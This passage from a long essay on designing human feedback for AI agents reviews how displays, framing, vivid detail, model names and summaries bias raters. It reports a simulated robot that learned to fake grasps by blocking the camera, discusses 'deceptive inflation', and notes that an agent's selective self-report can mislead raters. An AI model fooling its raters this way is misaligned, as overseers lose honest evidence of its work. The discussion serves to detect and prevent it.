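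*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) presents a metric for scoring conversations that gives later turns more weight. The metric checks every reply for relevance, consistency and contradictions of earlier statements. Each turn gets about 10.5% more weight than the one before it, so in a ten-turn conversation the first turn gets 6% of the weight and the last gets 15%. The metric also adds a bonus for improvement and a penalty for decline. If scores in that conversation rise steadily by 0.02 per turn, the bonus adds 0.05 to the total score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

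The evidence for this weighting is a single comparison. The metric's scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of whole conversations, and at 0.70 when Shil and Samui replaced the recency weights with equal ones. They did not test weights that favour early turns. Their conversations came from a benchmark designed to test whether assistants keep track of what was said earlier. An assistant can contradict itself only after it has said something, so later turns may simply contain more of the important failures.

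By contrast, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, state that early turns have a disproportionate influence on how people perceive a conversation. Their formula reserves a fixed share of the weight for each of the first two turns and divides the rest equally among the others. But the share they chose for their main results doesn't favour early turns:

| Share reserved for each of the first two turns | Turns in the conversation | Weight of each later turn |
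|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 8.75% |
| 10% (main results) | 10 | 10% |
| 5% | 10 | 11.25% |
| 10% (main results) | 6 | 20% |

The score for a full ten-turn conversation is a plain average of its turns. If a conversation ends sooner because the simulated user has reached their goal, its first two turns count less than the others. Early turns count more in a full-length conversation only at the 15% setting. Changing the share between 5% and 15% did not alter the ranking of the AI models.

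Gong and colleagues also report a "warm-up effect". For 16 of the 17 models they tested, an AI judge rated the first two replies as less empathetic than the later ones. These ratings don't measure how much each reply affects a person's overall verdict. AI models also played the users, so there was no human verdict to compare with the ratings.

Gong and colleagues support their claim about early turns by citing Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, which does use human judgments. People rated their satisfaction with about 2,100 of their own conversations with an AI assistant. They tolerated small errors in the assistant's first response, but satisfaction fell once the response was too far off. Satisfaction was also related to how closely the replies stuck to the user's goal as the conversation went on, and to whether the assistant recovered from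 early errors. A bad start may therefore matter much less when the assistant recovers.

The two older chatbot studies described earlier found that overall ratings were more closely related to later turns than to earlier ones. The evidence as a whole weakly suggests that late turns count more in overall ratings, but it comes from short conversations and doesn't justify a fixed weighting for agent trajectories. A developer who has both step scores and overall verdicts can use them to estimate the weights. Those weights would describe how raters judge, but the developer would still have to decide whether agents should learn from that pattern.

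### When similar behaviour gets different feedback

The order of material can also affect ratings over a whole session, as the rater's standards change. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this in existing data from 50 people who had watched agents learn three video games (bowling, searching for treasure and hide-and-seek). Each person gave continuous feedback between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes per game.

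Ji and Chen searched for segments that looked alike but occurred at least 100 time steps apart. In the examples they show, the same person gave very different feedback to near-identical segments. They suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to pursue the goal.

Lapses in attention could produce the same inconsistency. The feedback may also have been reasonable. Each segment contained only three consecutive images, so an agent entering a room for the first time can look just like one returning to a room it has already searched. The person watching would have known which visit it was, and the second deserves a lower score.

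To reduce the effect of changing standards, Ji and Chen turned the scores into preferences between segments within windows of about five seconds, treating differences of less than 5% of the feedback range as ties. They then trained a separate reward model for each person. Among the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, this method produced better agents than training directly on the raw scores in all three games. Among all 50, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. Combining the 50 reward models by a vote gave the best results overall.

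Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the time window and compared segments from the whole session. This is some evidence that standards drifted. If the inconsistency were only random noise, comparing distant segments should have worked about as well as comparing neighbouring ones. However, they ran this test only with the 15 highest scorers.

Five-second windows don't work for a log that takes hours to read, but the same principle applies. A rater who scores agent A on Monday and agent B on Friday may apply a different standard to each, so comparing both runs in one session is safer. Developers who need separate scores can give each rater the runs in a different random order, so that no agent is always scored when raters are strictest or most tired.

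## Choosing the display: number lists, graphs, logs, video and vivid detail

Raters can combine the same step values by different rules depending on whether they see a column of numbers or a bar chart. Logs, screenshots and videos differ even more, because each omits some details and makes others prominent.

### The same discomfort as a list and as a graph

The people who read Varey and Kahneman's lists of discomfort ratings neglected length, even though they had each whole list in front of them and nothing to remember. Length should have been easy to notice, because the sequences in their booklets ranged from 15 to 35 minutes.

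Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that the list format was partly responsible for duration neglect. People can fairly easily average a column of numbers by eye, and an average doesn't reflect how many numbers there are. The table applies three possible rules to short sequences of discomfort ratings, where lower is better.

| Ratings | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
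|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, 6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

Averaging and the peak-end rule can both explain why those readers rated the second sequence better than the first. Comparing the first sequence with the third would distinguish between the two rules, because the extra 6 makes the experience seem worse to someone who averages and better to someone who follows the peak and the end.

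In Liersch and McKenzie's first experiment, 113 students rated 36 sequences from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (extremely bad). One group saw plain lists. Another saw bar charts with ten columns, enough for the longest session (50 minutes), so a 15-minute session left seven columns empty. A third saw lists with ten boxes, with the unused boxes left blank. If the charts worked only by reminding people how long a session could be, the boxes should have worked too.

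Across the two list formats, the average rating rose only from 45 for 15-minute sessions to 48 for 35-minute ones. With the charts, each increase in length raised the ratings significantly, for a total rise of about 12 points, calculated from the published averages.

Liersch and McKenzie conclude that the charts eliminated duration neglect, which slightly overstates the result. A student who reported the percentage of the chart that was filled would have given average ratings of 15, 25 and 35 for the three lengths, a rise of 20 points. The actual rise was a little over half that.

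Liersch and McKenzie also estimated which rule best explained each student's ratings. The table includes a second experiment, which used the same chart and two variations of it.

| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with ten boxes | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Chart with ten columns, first experiment | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |
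| Chart with ten columns, second experiment | 33% | 28% | 38% | 3% |
| Chart cut off where the session ended | 13% | 44% | 33% | 10% |
| Chart stretched to a fixed width | 18% | 38% | 38% | 5% |

The ten-column chart made adding far more common, but most people who saw it still used another rule. The large difference between the two kinds of list is harder to explain, and Liersch and McKenzie think it is probably random variation. This suggests the percentages are fairly rough.

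Group averages can hide these differences between people. For the plain lists, the group's average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the lists' averages and at 0.84 with their peak-end scores, so the two rules looked almost equally good. Yet three times as many people averaged as followed the peak and the end. When Liersch and McKenzie removed the peak-end followers, who were 19% of the group, the correlations became 0.95 and 0.63. A developer who pools labels from many raters could therefore misjudge how most of them reach their verdicts. Where there are enough labels, the developer should fit the rules to each rater separately.

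### What the time axis does

People could judge a bar chart by adding up the bars or by estimating how much of the chart they fill. With ten columns in every chart, both methods give the same ranking. Liersch and McKenzie's second experiment, with 120 students, used sessions of different lengths, so the two methods could give different rankings. Some charts stopped where the session ended, and others stretched the bars so that every session filled the same width. In both, the filled share of the chart depends on the average rating, not the total.

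With these two charts, people again gave little weight to length, and ratings rose only from 45 for the shortest sessions to 50 for the longest. The two charts produced almost identical results, even though one stops when the session ends and is therefore visibly longer for longer sessions. Making length visible was not enough to make people take it into account.

In a third experiment, 94 students made quick calculations from lists or charts. They said averaging felt easier and more natural than adding with lists, and this preference was even stronger with charts. But with charts, they found estimating the filled area about as easy as averaging. This suggests that graphs lead people to judge area, which is equivalent to adding only if every graph has the same frame. So it is only roughly true that lists lead people to average and graphs lead them to add.

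The charts didn't seem to work by making people more careful. After the first experiment, 84% of the students who saw lists and 89% of those who saw charts said they had estimated their answers by eye.

The frame could affect how a developer compares the shop agents' runs. Suppose a developer uses a chart five units tall to compare a run in which agent A fixes six bugs, each fix worth 3, with a run in which A stops after three fixes.

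| Run | Total | Filled share, always six columns | Filled share, cut off or stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, six fixes | 18 | 60% | 60% |
| A, three fixes | 9 | 30% | 60% |

Many plotting programs fit the axis to the data by default, which would make the two runs look equally good to someone judging by area. The developer can plot both runs on the same axis, but this works badly when their lengths differ greatly. If one run has 20 steps and the other has 1,000, the shorter one takes up 2% of the width, and a destructive step in the longer one is easy to miss.

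The developer also has to decide whether the axis shows steps or time. If a bar's width shows how long a step lasted, its area is the step's value multiplied by its duration. That makes sense for a payment page that is down for an hour, but not for a bug fix, because a fix that took an hour would look sixty times as valuable as the same fix made in a minute.

### Where the values in a graph would come from

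Discomfort ratings come from the person who feels the discomfort, but someone has to assign a value to each of an agent's steps before a developer can graph them. If the true values were available, there would be little need for the rater's verdict.

A developer could plot something measurable, such as the number of failing tests or how many minutes customers were unable to pay. These figures are fairly reliable but cover only part of what matters. The developer could instead ask raters to score the steps, then show them a graph of their scores before they give an overall verdict. The graph would help them combine judgments they have already made.

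A reward model could also supply the values. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ask people to compare two full robot trajectories on separate qualities, such as speed and safety, which the raters can name themselves. The resulting model scores the recording up to each moment for a chosen quality and adds up these scores:

$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g(o_{1:i},\, l)$$

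Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $l$ describes the quality in words, $o_{1:i}$ is everything observed up to moment $i$, and $g$ is the score at that moment. A developer could plot $g$ over time to show where a robot was careful or careless.

Torne and colleagues use the scores to train robots, and their method beat training on success labels or single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. This suggests that the scores contain useful information, though individual scores may still be wrong. If raters judged a run from a graph of such scores, their labels would partly reproduce the model's scoring, including its mistakes.

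The position of the zero line also matters. If it is one unit too low, every step appears to be worth 1 more than it is. Agent B's total then appears to be 13 instead of 7, and the version with the neutral logout appears to be worth 14, as if the logout had added value. A correct graph of B would also have a bar below the line for the lost addresses, and the rater would have to subtract its area from the rest. Liersch and McKenzie's charts showed only discomfort, so we can't tell from them how well people do this subtraction.

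A running total would avoid the subtraction. B's would go 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 7, and would stay at 7 after the logout. The last point is the total, so a rater who looked mainly at the end would still see the right number. But the steep rise at the end might appeal to raters who like improvement. Trends affected Ariely and Zauberman's investors less when values changed in distinct steps, so drawing the line as separate steps might weaken that appeal, though this extrapolates from investments to agents.

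### Vivid detail and important detail

Most people who rate agents see logs, screenshots or videos, where some events stand out much more than others. Psychologists call information vivid if it attracts attention and stirs the imagination, for example because it is emotional, concrete or close at hand. Researchers have made messages more vivid with photographs, personal stories and concrete words. But an event is important only if it greatly affects what the judgment is supposed to measure.

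In the record of an agent's run, an important event can easily be less noticeable than a trivial one. A command that overwrites customers' addresses may leave one dull line in the log, while a harmless failed test fills the screen with red text. In a video, the same command takes a fraction of a second, while waiting for a page to load takes much longer.

Psychologists have had trouble showing that vivid events dominate people's judgments. In a 1982 review, Taylor and Thompson concluded that the effect in laboratory studies was "weak if existent at all". One possible reason is that these studies usually had people give their full attention to a single message, so the vivid details had no other material to draw attention away from. If that is the reason, vivid events could still bias feedback on agents, because raters reading a long log have to divide their attention among thousands of lines.

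When Frey and Eagly let people pay attention to whatever they liked in a 1993 study, the vivid message was less persuasive than the plain one. Collins and colleagues had suggested in 1988 that the persuasive effect of vividness might be an illusion. People in their experiments judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but those messages didn't change their attitudes any more than plain ones did. A developer therefore can't rely on raters to say whether a display influenced them.

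A more recent analysis, Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), did find an effect across 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages moved attitudes toward the message's position by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. The attitude effect means that a randomly chosen person who saw a vivid message would agree with it more than one who saw a plain version about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference. Without the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22, and the 59% became 55%.

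Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola dropped 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they couldn't get the text or the necessary data. They also excluded non-significant results that earlier researchers had reported without averages, which probably removed some of the weakest effects. They judged publication bias unlikely because their test for it wasn't significant, but the results were close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

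The effect also varied a lot between experiments. It was larger where people remembered more of the message, although this comparison is based on eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive. Personal testimonials had an especially large effect on intentions, but only five experiments measured this. If testimonials also affect people who rate agents, an angry message from one customer in the log might influence a rater more than a count of all the customers affected.

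Whether vivid detail raises or lowers a judgment may depend on how favourable the information it brings to mind is, as Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) argue in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*. If so, a screenshot of the working payment page would raise B's score, and a screenshot of a parcel label with the wrong address would lower it. Their experiments supported the idea, but none of the three effects that Blondé and Girandola calculated from them is statistically significant on its own.

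### When vivid detail distracts

Vivid detail can also make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, compared imagery that fits a message with imagery that doesn't. Their first experiment used a warning about smoking, alcohol and overeating. The version with fitting imagery said that drinking slows reactions and so leads to "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while the other said that it slows them "to a snail's pace". Readers remembered about 6.5 arguments from the first version and about 4.2 from the second, the same as from a plain version.

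In the second experiment, 288 students read a message arguing that airlines shouldn't publicise terrorist threats. Half received strong arguments and half received weak ones, such as the claim that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The students then rated their agreement from 1 to 9.

| Version of the message | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
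| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, with images that fit the message | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| Vivid, with images that don't fit | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |

Images that didn't fit the message left average agreement almost unchanged, at about 4.7, but reduced the gap between strong and weak arguments by more than 40% compared with the plain version. Across all students, only the difference between the two vivid versions was statistically significant. The effect appeared mainly among students who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking, although the difference between them and the other students fell just short of significance.

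Blondé and Girandola found no evidence that it mattered whether the vivid detail fitted the message. But they compared how much messages persuaded people on average, so they could have missed an effect that makes good and bad arguments harder to tell apart without changing the average.

This second kind of effect would be a serious problem for feedback on agents. Irrelevant pop-ups, animations and error messages might bring the ratings of good and bad runs closer together without changing the average rating. A developer who only compared the average ratings from two displays would miss this. This is extrapolation, since the experiments tested written and spoken arguments, and a log mostly records events. The part of a trajectory most like an argument is the agent's closing message.

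### Danger that raters could not ignore

In Müller's study of person detection near railways, participants did judge an AI. Before they started, they watched a video explaining that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess risk. Their ratings still depended more on where a missed person was standing than on any other factor in the study. The table shows the average ratings from the first experiment for misses where the person was relatively hard to see or identify.

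| Distance from the train | Missed person in the train's path | Missed person outside its path |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 metres | 36.3 | 68.6 |
| 40 to 80 metres | 56.9 | 76.5 |
| Over 80 metres | 62.3 | 81.9 |

The gap between the most and least dangerous positions was 46 points on a 100-point scale, and 42 and 40 in the other two experiments. Visibility explains some of this gap, because a person close to the train looks larger and is easier to spot. But danger also mattered when the missed person was in plain sight, where the AI scored about 45 if the person was in the train's path and about 65 if not. Distance made no significant difference in those cases.

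Müller suggests that participants judged whether the AI would help prevent a collision instead of whether it had found the people. A few marked it down for highlighting people who were obviously safe, although it was supposed to highlight them.

A person lying in front of a train is both vivid and important, so we can't tell from the study which quality drove the ratings. The participants were right that the miss matters to the railway. But a developer who wanted to know how well the AI detects people would get ratings that also reflected how vivid or important the miss was, even though the raters had been told what the system can't do.

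A developer could ask for two ratings, one for detection and one for danger, much as Torne and colleagues ask about speed and safety separately. Cropping the tracks out of the images would remove the evidence of danger, but it could also remove context that raters need to identify a partly hidden person. Müller did not test either remedy.

### What the display leaves out

Raters in Müller's study could see more than the question required. A display can also leave out something raters need. OpenAI's announcement of its work with Christiano and colleagues, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

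The training method explains how this can happen. On a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it, so raters give both the same label and the reward model learns to score them equally. Moving the hand in front of the object is presumably easier than grasping it, so the robot can reach the high score sooner that way. The robot doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, and more labels from the same camera wouldn't help.

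OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, and reported that this addressed the problem. They did not report how often false grasps occurred before or after the change. A second camera angle should also help, because a real grasp and a false one look different from the side.

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later theoretical paper, studies this kind of failure more generally, where an AI is trained to produce observations that look good to people instead of outcomes that are good. One possible result is "deceptive inflation", in which the AI's performance looks better than it is. The paper also explores a possible correction, modeling what the human believes after seeing only part of what happened.

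Each way of showing an agent's run similarly leaves something out. A log can record that the agent changed a web page without showing that the new button covers the old one. A screenshot would show the overlap, but not a file the agent deleted in the background. A video of the screen would also leave out the deleted file, and raters can easily miss a fast action unless they can pause. For B's run, screenshots of the shop would show the repaired payment page, but only the log or the database would show the lost addresses.

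Before collecting labels, a developer can look for such gaps by listing the harms that matter and checking that each would be visible in the chosen display. If a harm wouldn't be visible, the developer can add the missing evidence, such as a count of the database records that changed, next to the relevant step.

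## Wording the outcomes: gains and losses, time windows and labels

After choosing a display, a developer still has to decide how to describe the outcomes in it. "Passed 85 of 100 tests" and "failed 15 of 100 tests" describe the same result. A net gain of 10 for the day and a list of the day's twenty ups and downs also describe the same result. A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same outcomes in different words or against a different reference point.

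### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so they were told that 400 people would die under the first.

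| Description | People | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their model of risky choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Suppose the value of an outcome is the square root of the number of lives, with a minus sign for deaths. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option is better. When the options are described as deaths, the gamble is better, because 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3. This example leaves out the full theory's adjustment of the probabilities.

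A recent replication found the same effect, but smaller. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four such choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices described as gains and 47.5% of those described as losses. The gap was 24 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981.

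The usual wording of the sure option, "200 people will be saved", leaves out what happens to the other 400. DeKay therefore varied which outcomes each description included.

| What the descriptions mention | Gamble chosen, gain wording | Gamble chosen, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the sure option, all of the gamble (usual wording) | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| All of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
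| Gain wording: good side of the sure option, bad side of the gamble. Loss wording: the opposite | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Gain wording: bad side of the sure option, good side of the gamble. Loss wording: the opposite | 62.0% | 20.7% |

Describing both options fully reduced the gap to 10 points, while selective descriptions widened it to 71 points or reversed it. If this carries over to agents, giving both numbers for both runs matters more than the choice between "fixed" and "broken". A report that lists one agent's repairs and the other agent's remaining faults could produce almost any preference.

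### Judging a run step by step or by its net result

Describing a long run also means choosing a time window. The same run can be shown as separate steps, hourly results or a single daily figure, and people who see only the small results don't always combine them correctly.

Tversky and Kahneman showed this by asking 150 people to make two choices together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. Most also preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who picked both ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so the win is $10 larger and the loss $10 smaller. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

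Windows matter even more if losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. Suppose a loss counts double:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a person counts losses double and is offered a bet with an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. Judged alone, the bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 2 × 100 = 0, so the person has no reason to take it. Two such bets have a one-quarter chance of winning 400 in total, a one-half chance of winning 100 and a one-quarter chance of losing 200. Judged together, they are worth 100 + 50 − 100 = 50, or 25 per bet. Each bet is worth more when the two are judged together because a win often offsets a loss before the person doubles the loss.

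| Bets judged together | Chance of an overall loss | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 25 |
| 5 | 19% | 41 |
| 10 | 17% | 46 |

The value per bet approaches 50, the average amount of money that each bet pays.

*Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) used this idea to explain why stocks have earned so much more than bonds. Stocks often fall over short periods, so loss-averse investors who check them frequently see many losses and demand a high return for holding them.

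*The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997) tested the explanation in an experiment. Participants divided money between two funds, one modelled on stocks and one on bonds, and learned from experience how each performed. Some saw monthly results, and others saw results combined over one year or five years. The people with the most frequent feedback had the most information, yet they took the least risk and earned the least money. When the researchers raised all the payoffs enough to eliminate losses, people took more risk.

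Many studies have supported this account, but Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) note in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* that some recent evidence suggested the effect occurred only in highly artificial settings.

Applying it to agents is an inference. Agent C from the earlier example makes six cosmetic fixes worth 1 each. A new agent, D, works by trial and error. In each of ten rounds it breaks something in the shop (−2), then repairs it and adds an improvement (+3).

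| Agent | True total | Value if losses count double, step by step | Value if losses count double, net result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 10 | −10 | 10 |

A loss-averse rater who reads the steps would prefer C, and one who sees only the daily result would prefer D. Labels from the step-by-step display could therefore teach agents to avoid useful experiments, much as frequent feedback made investors cautious. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the investors were choosing future risks, while raters judge finished work.

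The net result isn't always the better display, because it hides harm that a later success outweighs but doesn't undo. Agent B's total of 7 doesn't show that some customers' addresses are gone. The shop's owner may also have good reason to count harm double, for instance if each breakage annoys customers. That extra weight belongs in the step values, so that it applies whatever window the rater sees. A reasonable compromise is to show each failure next to its repair, with their combined result, and to list unrepaired failures separately.

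The reference point can also shift during a run. Tversky and Kahneman describe someone at a racetrack who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet that could win it back. Compared with the present moment, the bettor could gain $140 or lose $10. Compared with the start of the day, they could break even or be down $150, and prospect theory predicts that this second view makes the bet more tempting. Similarly, B's payment repair looks like a large gain compared with a broken page, but only a return to normal compared with a working shop. Raters can apply the same baseline only if the developer tells them what it is.

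### Stating what an option does not deliver

People choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later often take the small one. *The Hidden-Zero Effect* (Gross, Magen and Dweck, 2008) found that they do so less often when each option also states that they will get nothing at the other time. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *In Money Matters, Patience can Profit*, people chose between "$5 now and $0 later" and "$0 now and $6.20 later" instead of between "$5 now" and "$6.20 later". The effect appeared in one online sample with hypothetical money and another with real money.

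Gross and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The zeros might make each option look like a sequence, so that people choose the one that improves. Or they might remind people what they give up by choosing each option.

Read, Olivola and Hardisty (2016) separated these explanations in *The Value of Nothing* by adding one zero at a time. The table shows the results from 262 British adults, who made 27 choices each, and illustrates the wording with a single example.

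| Wording | Chose the larger, later reward |
|---|---|
| $100 today, or $150 in a year | 42% |
| $100 today, or **$0 today and** $150 in a year | 44% |
| $100 today **and $0 in a year**, or $150 in a year | 58% |
| Both zeros | 58% |

Only the zero attached to the early reward made a difference. Read and colleagues conclude that people already notice what they give up by waiting, but think too little about what they give up by taking the early reward.

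Their first study, with 710 people, also provides evidence against the idea that people simply like improvement. One version added a payment of $0 halfway through the delay to both options. This made the sooner option a falling sequence and the later option a rising one, without showing what either option gave up. People chose the later reward 51% of the time in this version, 52% when the question mentioned no zeros, and 65% when it included both of the usual zeros.

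Logs have the same gap, because they record what an agent did but rarely what it left undone. Suppose one agent has fixed two buttons by noon, and another spends all day repairing the payment page. A rater may be more patient with the second agent if the first one's entry says "two buttons fixed by noon, no further improvements by evening". A table with the same rows for both runs, including rows where the result is "none", would give raters this information without favouring either agent.

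This effect is also untested for agents. Raters aren't waiting for a reward of their own, so impatience may play little part in their judgments. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on the outcomes being in the future, since Read and colleagues cite an earlier study by Radu and colleagues that also found it for past outcomes.

### What raters are told about the model

Words can affect a judgment before the rater sees any work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models, three GPT and three Claude. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and ability scores. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of them, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one from that family for the rest. A participant could be using GPT-3.5 while believing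 it was GPT-5.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use, before use (1–5) | Intelligence, before use (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model to create an image, write a job-related message and invent humorous acronyms. Afterwards, people who had read the flattering description lowered their ratings and those who had read the unflattering one raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that a smaller gap remained between the two groups.

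The description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which improved with the model's actual strength. But the quality of a person's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. On standardized scales, the relationship was −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither significant. Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted the change much better, at 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence.

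Morabito and colleagues conclude that such ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model itself. The evidence for that comparison is weaker than the evidence that descriptions matter. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Scores this noisy would hide some of the influence of quality. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also an opinion about the model, so we would expect it to go along with a better rating. Because each person used only one model, the study doesn't show how names affect a choice between two.

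Still, hiding names takes little effort, and several of the projects described earlier already do it. The developer should also remove version numbers, benchmark scores and rankings, and check whether the model's name appears inside the log. This may not be enough, since raters who know a model well may recognise its style. Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring expectations instead, so that researchers can account for them in the analysis.

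A model's name can distort ratings more when the rater works with the agent than when the rater reads a finished log. In the acronym task, people who thought they had a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were closer to the model's own wording. The name changed the interaction, so people who were given different names rated different trajectories and also had different expectations.

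An agent's stated confidence is harder to deal with than a brand name because it is part of the agent's behaviour, and a false confident statement should lower the agent's rating. Morabito and colleagues didn't vary stated confidence, but they cite earlier research in which people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. A developer could ask raters to judge the work first, then show them the statement and ask whether the work justified it.

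### Whether a changed answer is an error

A rater who expects more from a famous model is not obviously making a mistake, because a good reputation is some evidence of good work. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about framing in general in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. Calling a framing effect irrational assumes that the two descriptions convey the same information and that the person already has a definite preference, and they argue that both assumptions often fail.

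The first can fail because speakers don't choose their words at random. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. Someone who says a treatment has an 85% survival rate may be hinting that other treatments do worse, and a listener who responds to the hint is using real information.

McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment testing whether such inferences alone can produce a framing effect. One group valued a basketball player more highly when he "made 40% of shots" than when he "missed 60%". A second group read one of the two descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read about shots made gave lower estimates. A third group saw both of the player's percentages and an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read about shots made, even though nobody had framed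 the player's record for them. In another experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what was typical.

The second assumption fails when a person's values don't determine which option to choose. Someone may want both to guarantee that some people survive and to give everyone a chance, without having decided which matters more. If one description brings the first goal to mind and another brings the second, neither choice is clearly wrong.

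People don't always regard their own inconsistency as an error. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, 45% of participants rated the same ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". The researchers then showed the two descriptions side by side and let everyone revise their answers, but only 15% did. Asking raters to reconcile their labels may therefore leave much of the inconsistency in place.

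This defence has limits. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that hidden information explains choices like the disease problem, where both options use the same kind of wording. Others had attributed the effect to the incomplete description of the sure option, but DeKay found that a smaller effect remained even with complete descriptions. Hints or undecided values also cannot justify choosing $240 and −$760 over $250 and −$750. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such combinations are errors but doubt that they are common outside the laboratory. They may be more common in feedback on agents, where a developer adds up many judgments that raters made separately.

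For a developer, the label's accuracy matters more than whether the rater was rational. If software chooses the wording at random, the wording contains no information about the run, so even a sensible inference from it makes the label less accurate. If a person or a model chose the wording after reading the log, it may contain information, but that information is partly the writer's opinion. The basketball results suggest that, in both cases, raters would have less reason to guess from the wording if they saw passes and failures together, along with the number of tests a typical agent passes.

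The Bradley–Terry model gives every trajectory a single number, which causes a different problem when a rater's values are undecided. Suppose a rater can't decide between agents A and B, and still can't decide after A also corrects a small typo. If the developer records both comparisons as ties, the model learns to score A the same with or without the correction, although the rater would always choose the corrected version. When a rater's answer keeps changing with the wording, leaving the pair out of training is safer than recording a tie.

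## Showing a summary instead of the full record

Few raters will read all of a long log, however carefully the developer words it. If a log takes a little over three hours to read, a 300-word summary keeps roughly one word in 160. Raters who have the full log also miss parts of it, because they skim. Some of the log will be left out either way, but the developer can choose who or what decides which parts.

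### Three kinds of summary

A rater may see the agent's self-report (its account of what it did, usually given at the end), a summary written by another model, or an extract of the original evidence.

| What the rater sees | Who chooses what to leave out | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent under review | The agent under review |
| Summary by another model | The other model, following the developer's instructions | The other model |
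| Extract of the evidence | A person, a model or a fixed rule | The record itself |

The self-report requires no extra step, because agents usually write one anyway. But the agent chooses what to include and how to word it. A second model isn't summarizing its own work, which removes one source of bias, though it can still misread the log or change its tone. An extract avoids rewording, but ten genuine lines showing passed tests can mislead a rater if the extract omits the line where the agent overwrote the addresses. Extracts should come mainly from the agent's commands and their results, which the surrounding software records automatically, because the agent's messages are also self-reports.

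### Two truthful summaries of one run

Selection can reverse a verdict without a single false statement. Suppose a rater has to choose between agent B and agent C, which made six cosmetic fixes worth 1 each. The rater reads a complete summary of C's run and one of these two summaries of B's:

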